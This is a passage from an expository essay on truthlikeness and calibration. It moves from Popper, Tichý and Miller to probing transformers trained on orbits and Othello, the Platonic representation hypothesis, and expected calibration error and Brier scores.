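$A$ is at least as close to the truth as $B$ if every true consequence of $B$ is also a consequence of $A$, and every false consequence of $A$ is also a consequence of $B$. $A$ is closer if it also has a true consequence that $B$ lacks, or lacks a false consequence that $B$ has.

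Popper's definition works well for true claims. "Between 49,000 and 51,000" has all the consequences of "between 40,000 and 60,000" and some further true ones, so it is closer to the truth. But the definition never ranks one false theory above another, as Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974. According to Oddie's *Popper on Truthlikeness* (1986), Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but did not publish it. Oddie and Cevolani's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (2022) gives the proof in two halves.

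**Adding a truth to a false theory also adds a falsehood.** Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both false, and $A$ entails a truth $a$ that $B$ doesn't. Since $A$ is false, it also entails some falsehood $f$, and so the false conjunction "$a$ and $f$". $B$ can't entail this conjunction, because it would then entail $a$. So $A$ has a false consequence that $B$ lacks.

For example, let $B$ be the false claim "The town has exactly 50,000 inhabitants", and suppose that the town has a station. If $A$ adds to $B$ the claim that the town has a station, it gains that truth but also the falsehood "The town has a station and exactly 50,000 inhabitants".

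**Removing a falsehood also removes a truth.** Now suppose that $B$ entails a falsehood $g$ that $A$ doesn't. As before, $A$ entails some falsehood $f$. The sentence "if $f$ then $g$" is true, because in logic an if-then sentence is true whenever its first part is false. $B$ entails this sentence because $B$ entails $g$. $A$ doesn't entail it, because $A$ entails $f$ and would then also entail $g$. So $A$ lacks a true consequence that $B$ has.

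Let $B$ be "The town has exactly 50,000 inhabitants and Jones is the mayor", and suppose both claims are false. Let $A$ be $B$ without the claim about Jones. $A$ loses a falsehood, but it also loses the truth "If the town has exactly 50,000 inhabitants, then Jones is the mayor".

To be closer than $B$, a false theory $A$ would need an extra truth or one falsehood fewer, but either change violates the other half of the definition. So on Popper's account, 50,000 is no closer to the truth than 5,000. A falsehood also can't be as close as a tautology, because a tautology has no false consequences. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls Popper's reaction to the theorem disappointing. He replied that verisimilitude didn't need a precise logical definition.

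Comparing only the true consequences doesn't help, because adding a claim to a false theory, however absurd the claim, could then bring the theory closer to the truth and would never take it further away. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer than "There are nine planets". A better repair is to count only some consequences as relevant. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner count simple claims and "or" combinations of them, such as "hot or windy". "A station and exactly 50,000 inhabitants" is then no longer an extra error. But it is hard to say which claims are simple, and the main rival to Popper's approach faces the same difficulty.

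### Counting errors about the weather

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently proposed measuring closeness to the truth by the similarity between ways the world could be. In Tichý's example, the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possibilities. The distance of each possibility from the truth is the number of points on which it is wrong. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" has a distance of 1, "cold, dry and windy" 2, and "cold, dry and still" 3. All three are false, and most people would rank them in this order.

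An incomplete claim leaves several possibilities open, so measuring its closeness to the truth requires a rule for combining their distances. Tichý took the average. "Hot and rainy" leaves two possibilities open, at distances 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. "Hot" leaves four open, at 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average is 1. A tautology leaves all eight open, and its average is 1.5. The false claim "cold, rainy and windy", at distance 1, is therefore closer to the truth than a tautology and as close as the true but less informative claim "hot".

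For the town's population, the natural distance is the difference between two numbers:

| Answer | True? | Average distance from 50,212 | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50,000 | No | 212 | 212 |
| Exactly 5,000 | No | 45,212 | 45,212 |
| Between 40,000 and 60,000 | Yes | About 5,000 | 0 |
| Between one and ten billion | Yes | About 5 billion | 0 |

Averaging the distances ranks the false answer "exactly 50,000" above the true range. Using only the smallest distance ranks the range above that false answer, but it does the same for "between one and ten billion", because this rule ignores how much an answer leaves open. Ilkka Niiniluoto combines the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances, which penalises broad answers. His rule also gives some odd results, such as placing "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although "still" adds another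 mistake.

Measuring closeness to the truth by average distance conflicts with Popper's principle that the more informative of two truths is always closer to the whole truth. There are eight planets. "Eight, or between 10 and 20" is true and has an average distance of about 6.4. "Eight, 19 or 20" is also true and rules out more, so Popper's principle counts it as closer to the truth, but its average distance is larger, at about 7.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case like this as a reason to doubt Popper's principle. "19 or 20" is further from the truth than "between 10 and 20", and it would be strange if adding "eight" to both claims reversed their order.

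Schurz and Weingartner object that there is no objective way to choose among these rules. This is a serious problem for comparing a range with a single figure, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 50,000 and 5,000, because each leaves only one possibility open, so there is nothing to combine.

### Miller's objection

Miller also attacked the idea of counting errors. He defined two new weather words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so both hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather are minnesotan. It is "arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. "Hot, rainy and windy" then becomes "hot, minnesotan and arizonan", and the other claims translate as follows:

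| Claim in our words | Errors | The same claim in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, though the weather hasn't changed. Defining the new words using the old ones doesn't make them artificial, because the old words can be defined equally well using the new ones: weather is rainy if and only if it is both hot and minnesotan, or neither. Someone who grew up with Miller's words could find "rainy" contrived. All three claims are false in either vocabulary, so the objection is a problem for closeness to the truth but not for truth itself.

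One reply is that some properties are more basic than others. David Armstrong held that developed science is our best guide to which ones are basic. But we might then be unable to estimate how close a theory is to the truth, because we wouldn't know which errors to count. Evidence can help here too, if basic properties are the ones that enter into causal relations. For example, rain wets the streets on hot and cold days alike, whereas minnesotan weather wets them only on hot days.

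Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ on one point, but their supposed translations differ on three, and he held that such relations are part of what makes a possibility the one it is. This avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two people could look at the same sky and make what seem to be the same mistakes, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common standard for judging who did better.

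Oddie's later approach, which makes closeness relative to a question, suggests a more modest reply. A list of possible answers isn't enough to define the question, since both vocabularies distinguish the same eight kinds of weather. The question must also specify which factors count and how much. For someone deciding what to wear, the relevant factors are heat, rain and wind, so "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake.

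Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines someone guessing how many legs there are in a house where everyone has two. The answer is 90. Mărginean judges 94 a better guess than 91, although 91 is numerically closer, because 91 is impossible if legs come in pairs. We can grant Miller that a claim is close to the truth only relative to some question, but once the question and its factors are fixed, how close an answer comes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

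### Features that don't match our words

A neural network learns its internal features in training, and they need not correspond to "rainy" or "windy". Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and a network stores it as "hot", "minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy) and "arizonan" (hot if and only if windy). If an error changes "hot" to "cold" and leaves the other two features alone, the network now represents the weather as cold, dry and still. A researcher who counts wrong features inside the network finds one error, but a user who asks about heat, rain and wind gets three wrong answers.

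The 97% accuracy figure for the Othello board in the previous section depends on a similar choice, which was to count by square. Suppose a network records whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, and separately records whose turn it is. If only the turn were wrong, the colour of every piece would be reversed. With 30 pieces on the board, that would be one error if we count what the network records, but 30 if we count squares.

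The replies to Miller have different consequences for such a network. If some properties are more basic than others, researchers should ask whether the network's features track causes in the world. In a field that people understand poorly, its features might even be better than ours, and then our way of counting errors would be misleading. On Tichý's view, the network's claims may not be comparable with ours at all. That seems too strong, because the network and a person can make opposite predictions about rain and one of them will be right.

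Judging closeness to the truth relative to a question fits the way people use these systems. A user who asks about rain can judge how close the answer is to the truth about rain, whatever features produced it. The internal features still matter for predicting which mistakes are likely to occur together. But we can't infer much about closeness to the truth from the percentage of features that are correct until we specify a question and work out what the features imply for it.

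### Partial truth

Newton da Costa and Steven French's approach in *Science and Partial Truth* (2003) needs no measure of distance. It starts from what inquiry has established so far. Suppose the records establish that the town has a station and no airport, but leave open whether it has a bus depot. A claim is partially true if there is some way of settling the open questions, without changing what is established, that would make the claim true in the ordinary sense.

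"The town has a station and a bus depot" is therefore partially true, and "The town has an airport" is not. The idea is meant for theories that scientists use as if they were true within a limited domain. Newton's mechanics fits what physicists have established about slow, everyday objects, and engineers can rely on it for such objects while knowing that it fails elsewhere.

Partial truth is weaker than its name suggests. "The town has a station and no bus depot" is also partially true, although it contradicts the earlier claim, so one of the two must be false. If the records establish only that the population is between 40,000 and 60,000, then 41,000 and 50,000 are both partially true, and neither ranks above the other. An invented name for the mayor would also be partially true if nothing in the records ruled it out. Da Costa and French also use accepted laws and other background claims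 to limit how open matters can be settled, which would exclude some invented claims but not a plausible name.

So a claim is partially true if what has been established does not rule it out. An incomplete truth, such as "between 40,000 and 60,000", is simply true. If a model's claims are only partially true relative to its training text, they may be false, and they may be far from the truth if the text is wrong.

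### Estimating closeness before the answer is known

To calculate that 50,000 is 212 too low, one has to know the true population. A model or a historian usually doesn't, but can still estimate how close an answer is. Niiniluoto's method is to work out how close the answer would be if each complete answer were true, and then to average the results, weighted by how probable each complete answer is. In terms of distance,

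$$\text{expected distance of } A=\sum_i P(C_i)\,d(A,C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the credence in complete answer $C_i$, and $d(A,C_i)$ is the distance of $A$ from the truth if $C_i$ is true.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in 50,000 and 0.25 each in 49,000 and 51,000. The expected distance from the truth is 500 for "exactly 50,000" and 1,000 for "exactly 51,000". The model therefore has reason to prefer 50,000 as an approximation, even though its credence that this figure is exactly right is only 0.5. In fact, all three figures are wrong. The estimated distances depend entirely on the credences, and they may be badly off if the records describe another town.

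### Closeness for credences

Credences can be closer to the truth or further from it. The ideal set of credences gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, and the Brier score measures how far a set falls short of this. In its simplest form, though, the score doesn't measure how close a false answer is to the true one, so a model that is certain of a wrong figure scores the same whether that figure is nearly right or far off.

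James Joyce, whose argument for coherent credences appeared in the previous section, thought the score would indirectly reflect closeness to the truth. He compared Kepler, who believed the Earth's orbit was an ellipse, with Copernicus, who believed it was a circle. Both were strictly wrong, but Kepler's belief supported many other beliefs that were true, such as that the Earth's average distance from the Sun varies with the season, and these would improve his total score.

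Oddie shows that this doesn't work if every answer counts equally. If the only questions are whether it is hot and whether it is rainy, there are four complete answers and eleven incomplete ones. When it is in fact hot and rainy, someone who is certain of any false complete answer is wrong about 8 of the 15, so "hot and dry" scores the same as "cold and dry".

The obvious remedy is to give some answers more weight. Oddie argues that no choice of weights can satisfy both of two attractive principles:

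- **Proximity:** moving all of one's credence to the closest possibility that one had left open never makes one's credences less accurate.
- **Propriety:** whatever credences someone holds, that person should expect them to score at least as well as any others.

Suppose again that it is hot and rainy. One person is certain that it is hot and dry. Another divides their credence equally among the three false complete answers. With equal weights, the first person's Brier score is $8/15$, or 0.53, and the second's is $16/45$, or 0.36. Lower is better, so the second person does better, but Proximity requires the first to do at least as well. Oddie proves that changing the weights can't remove this conflict, given some assumptions about how the score is built, including a limit on the penalty for any one error.

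Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong a requirement. A proper score can reward closeness to the truth if it gives weight to the right claims. For a population, these are claims of the form "The town has at least $n$ inhabitants". Suppose the town has 50,212 inhabitants. A model that is certain that the population is 50,000 is wrong about 212 of these claims, and one that is certain that it is 5,000 is wrong about 45,212. If each error adds one point to the penalty, the penalty equals the distance from the true population.

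Suppose instead that a model gives 0.5 to 50,000 and 0.5 to 50,424, which are both 212 away from the truth. The model has a credence of 0.5 in 424 of the "at least" claims, and each adds $0.5^2=0.25$ to its penalty, for a total of 106. That is half the penalty for certainty in 50,000, though none of the model's credence is any closer to the truth. This result violates Proximity. Schoenfield and Jeffrey Dunn defend it on the ground that spreading credence evenly among false possibilities can be valuable too. Schoenfield argues that this matters in practice when people don't know what decisions they will face. Her case is plausible here, since someone who planned for the average of the two figures would plan for exactly 50,212 people.

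Her proofs cover only particular kinds of question, and the weighted Brier score sometimes ranks credences higher even though they are further from the truth overall, because they are more evenly spread. Some scores that break Propriety avoid this, but they create a worse problem. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in 50,000 and 0.1 in 5,000, because someone may have dropped a zero. If the penalty were the average distance of its credence from the truth, then judged by its own credences, the model would get a better expected score if it moved the 0.1 from 5,000 to 49,999, with no new evidence. Training the model on that score would reward it for not reporting a reasonable doubt.

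Mărginean tries to save a single measure in another way, by scoring only the complete answers and setting the weights after the truth is known. In the example with heat and rain, he gives no weight to the two answers that make one mistake. But then certainty in "hot and dry" scores the same as an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", although he wants the first to score better. Oddie points out that the usual guarantee of Propriety also requires weights that don't depend on which answer is true.

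Schoenfield's approach seems the best of these for the town's population, because it keeps Propriety and still ranks 50,000 far above 5,000. The same weights may not suit every question. Douven argues in *Scoring in Context* that how probabilities should be scored depends heavily on context once false hypotheses can be more or less close to the truth. The dispute doesn't arise for the railway station, because there is only one way to be wrong about it. If the town has a station, a credence of 0.8 that it does is closer to the truth than one of 0.7 on all of these accounts.

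## Whether accurate prediction shows an accurate picture of the world

If a model predicted the town's population every year to within a few people, it would be natural to conclude that it had got something right about the town. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The model predicts new cases accurately.
2. The best explanation of its accuracy is that it represents how things are.
3. So its representation is at least approximately true.

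Philosophers of science use an argument of this form, the no-miracles argument, to defend successful theories. They say it would be a remarkable coincidence if a theory kept predicting correctly while being badly wrong about the world.

The second step depends on the rival explanations. Suppose the town has grown by 300 people a year for decades. A model that adds 300 to last year's figure will predict well, and so will one that represents births, deaths and people moving in and out. Their predictions might differ if the town's main employer closed, but until something like that happens, we can't tell from the population figures which kind of model we have.

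Astronomy has an example of the same gap between prediction and explanation. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very precisely. He couldn't explain why the orbits had this shape. Isaac Newton later derived the shape from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems.

### A network trained on orbits

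Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals as tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights, which is small by current standards.

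The network's predictions were excellent on solar systems outside the training data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe to find out what explained this accuracy. It examines how the network generalises from a small amount of new data, whereas the probes described earlier read information from the network's activations. Many different rules fit any small dataset, so a learner must favour some rules over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on Newtonian quantities such as mass and distance.

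The method is easiest to follow in Othello, which they also tested. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the board that results. The researchers invent a task by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, record its predictions for other lists of moves, and repeat the process with 100 different tasks. If the network generalises from the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state for input $x$, and $m_D(x)$ the network's prediction after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are

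$$R = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$S = P\big(m_D(x)\neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big),$$

rescaled so that 1 is the best possible result. Both are necessary, since a network that gave every input the same label would do perfectly on $R$ and score nothing on $S$.

In the orbit experiment, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. So the researchers used tasks whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

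### The force law

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, which means training it further, to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, including

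$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

In the first of these, distance has no effect on the force. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

These formulas probably aren't laws that the network represents. The search returns a formula however messy the predictions are, so a bizarre one that changes from sample to sample mostly indicates that the predictions follow no simple law. That still counts against the argument from prediction, because the positions do follow from a simple law and the network predicted them almost perfectly.

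A light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same path around a star, so very little about a planet's own mass can be learned from its orbit. The force depends on that mass, so the test could seem unfair. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. Because the masses stay constant along an orbit, the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It still did poorly, and the search returned a force that falls off exponentially with distance.

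In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received orbits with ten of the forces filled in and had to supply the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their answers were poor too. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so being able to state it didn't ensure that they applied it. Newer models may do better.

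The Othello results suggest that a network can instead learn just enough about the board to predict legal moves. A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always predicted a legal move. Yet it scored about the same as an untrained network on $R$ (0.703 against 0.708) and lower on $S$ (0.624 against 0.843). It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When a network was trained to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the boards it produced still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Its original training had rewarded it only for predicting moves, which it could do without tracking the rest of the board.

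The training was still useful. After further training to judge which colour had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not been trained on games. The game-trained transformer's picture of the board seems to have been coarse and uneven, with more detail where it helped to predict moves.

### Three changes to the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the orbit network failed and tests whether three general changes, with no physics built in, would help.

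**Continuous positions.** The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of space from data. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the original network's token representations and got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network with such an inaccurate map will struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, doubling the number of bins made the map's error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the training data made it about 2.2 times smaller. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

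**Noise in training.** When positions are represented as continuous numbers, small errors build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous positions gave more accurate predictions than tokens at every training set size tested.

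**A shorter memory.** These two changes produced a good predictor, but not a Newtonian one. The third change limited how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian mechanics gives

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf a_t$ its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. A network that sees only the last two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

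| Positions the network sees | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape and direction of the ellipse | Error in predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Lower |

Shortening the network's memory reduced the share of the variation in force that the probe left unexplained from about 10% to about 0.1%. It also made the predictions worse, because a curve fitted to fewer points is more sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy would therefore have favored the network with the less precise representation of force.

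This is a clear counterexample to the second step of the argument, if "how things are" means the forces that produce the motion. Still, the long-memory network represents the simulated planets as moving in ellipses, and they do, so its picture is true but incomplete. The gap would matter if conditions changed. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would be wrong for some time, while a calculation from the last two positions and the force would soon be right again. Liu and colleagues expect an advantage of this sort but didn't test for it.

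Their positive result also has limits. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, whereas the stars in the original experiment varied in mass. A linear probe also shows only that the force can be read from the activations. They didn't run an inductive bias probe on the short-memory network, so it's unclear whether the network would use the force in a new task.

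The argument from prediction is stronger when the predictions cover many kinds of task, since a shortcut that works for one is less likely to work for all of them. Vafa and colleagues found some support for this in Othello, where networks with better inductive bias scores also tended to do better on new questions about the board. Even then, as the previous section argued, calling a representation "approximately true" requires specifying the question it is approximately true about. For example, the orbit network was extremely accurate about positions but very inaccurate about forces.

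### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another version of the argument starts from many models instead of one. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when the networks differ in design, training data and type of input. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances. If a model trained on photographs and one trained on text develop the same representations, an obvious explanation is that both kinds of data come from the same world.

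Researchers compare two networks by how each relates items to one another, because the networks have different sizes and their units don't correspond. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions, ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If three of the ten images nearest to a photograph of a railway station are paired with captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the overlap for that item is 0.3. The score is the average overlap over all items. For unrelated representations it would be $10/1023$, or about 0.01.

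Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a more demanding measure, which uses the similarity of every pair of items. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the two models' tables of similarities, adjusted to have an average of zero in each row and column, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_A)_{ij}(K_B)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_A)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_B)_{ij}^2}}.$$

The two measures can give different results. If one model puts three items at distances 1, 2 and 10 from a fourth, and another puts them at 1, 2 and 3, the neighbours are in the same order but their distances differ.

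The original evidence was that neighbour overlap rose with the capability of the language model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues also reported results with CKA, which showed only a very weak trend.

### Correcting for chance similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to any shared picture of the world. The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. The similarity measure CKA is above zero even for independent random numbers, and this chance level rises as layers get wider relative to the number of items. The second is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers will match, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models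 have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone can produce. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a threshold that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, the corrected score is

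$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the capability of the language model:

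| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one representation to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which items are nearest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | A version of CKA limited to near neighbours | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

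Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them, even short ones. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It weakens the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) thought that the important contrast was between relations and distances, and that "local" was the wrong word for what models share. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Better models shared more links, even after correction, but agreement weakened sharply when the links' lengths also had to match.

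### The reply of October 2026

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a trend. Unlike the chance level of neighbour overlap, which is the same in every layer, the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations spread over. With 1,024 items, it is about 0.10 for two layers that each spread over 100 directions, and about 0.29 if each spreads over 300. After a shuffle, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be those with the greatest real similarity. If that chance level rises with model size faster than the real score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

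They tested this on four families of language models. The figures are average rank correlations between CKA and model size, so 1 would mean that the score always rose with size:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After correction, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, correction did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

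That conclusion seems right, though their results don't do much to establish convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this reversed the trend too. Scaling the activations differently also reversed the BLOOMZ trend at mid-depth, for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

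Shi and colleagues also re-examined the shared spanning trees. They found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly duplicated the evidence from neighbours.

The overlap is also modest in absolute terms. As a set of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. That is still well above chance, but the models shared fewer than 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Part of the fall occurs because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together and harder to tell apart. The overlap was much more stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set. Perhaps two models both group railway stations together but differ in which stations they place closest to each other.

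### Agreement with each other and with the world

These measurements test whether models agree with each other. To show agreement, researchers need similarity above chance that holds across measures, layers and ways of scaling the activations. The neighbour results provide much of this evidence for coarse groupings, but much less for distances. None of the measures compares a representation with the facts. If two models place the town on the coast because the same guidebook did, their agreement raises the score whether or not the guidebook is right.

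Showing that models agree with the world requires a separate record of how things are. The orbit researchers had one because they wrote the simulation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, also used simulated tasks, and found that networks more similar to a reference network can be less successful at a task. They trained networks built on several ready-made vision systems to predict what happens next in five environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Many of the networks grew more alike as they trained, but the one built on ResNet, an older type of vision system, stayed different. In the maze, the networks most similar to the reference network succeeded in 72 to 74% of trials, while a less similar one and the reference network itself succeeded in all of them.

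The remaining possibility is that models agree because they share data. Suppose two models each answer questions like "Does the town have a station?" correctly 80% of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is correct with probability $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94. If both copied their answers from the same timetable, their agreement is no further evidence, and the probability stays at 0.8.

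Comparing vision models with language models removes only some of this dependence, because people choose what to photograph and also write the captions. The comparison is most informative where photographs and text have different biases. For example, photographs constantly show that bananas are yellow, which writers leave out.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers, agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does when a sample grows. This fits the idea that the models are all estimating the same thing, and do so more accurately with more data. But that thing could be the world or just the way people write about it, since models have more data about both when a word is common.

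Controlling the training data could separate these explanations. Researchers could train two models on accounts of a town by writers who had each visited it and never read each other's work, and two more on accounts that all repeat one planted mistake. If the second pair agreed on the mistake as closely as the first pair agreed on the truth, shared data would be enough to explain agreement. Agreement within the first pair, on points where the writers had no common source, would be much better evidence that the models had learned something about the town.

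## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Researchers who have a record of which claims are true can compare a model's credences with the world instead of with another model. They usually do this by measuring calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every credence $p$, a share $p$ of the claims given that credence are true. Measuring this requires many claims, because a single claim is either true or false.

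### Three forecasters

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the claims into bins by credence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average credence and the share of claims that are true, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar p_m-\bar y_m\big|.$$

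Here $N$ is the number of claims, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ their average credence and $\bar y_m$ the share that are true. The Brier score, which earlier sections used, has no bins. For credences $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ it is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both. Suppose three forecasters judge the same 100 statements, of which 50 are true:

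| Forecaster | Credences | Outcomes | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for all 100 | 50 true | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 for 50, 0.1 for 50 | 45 true, 5 true | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 for 50, 0 for 50 | 48 true, 2 true | 0.04 | 0.04 |

B's credence was 0.1 away from the outcome on 90 statements, for a penalty of 0.01 each, and 0.9 away on the other ten, for a penalty of 0.81 each. The total is 9, or 0.09 per statement. C has no penalty on 96 statements and the full penalty of 1 on each of the other four.

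A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every statement a probability of 50% and half of them are true, but it can't tell which ones are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can push its ECE towards zero in this way, by always stating its overall accuracy. C has the best Brier score of the three, even though it is the only one with a calibration error.

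### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates into three parts. Group the statements by the exact credence they received, and let $\bar y$ be the share of all statements that are true. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

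Reliability measures calibration, and despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the share of true statements in each group differs from the overall share, so it is high when a forecaster separates true statements from false ones. Uncertainty depends only on the statements and is largest when half are true.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
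|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
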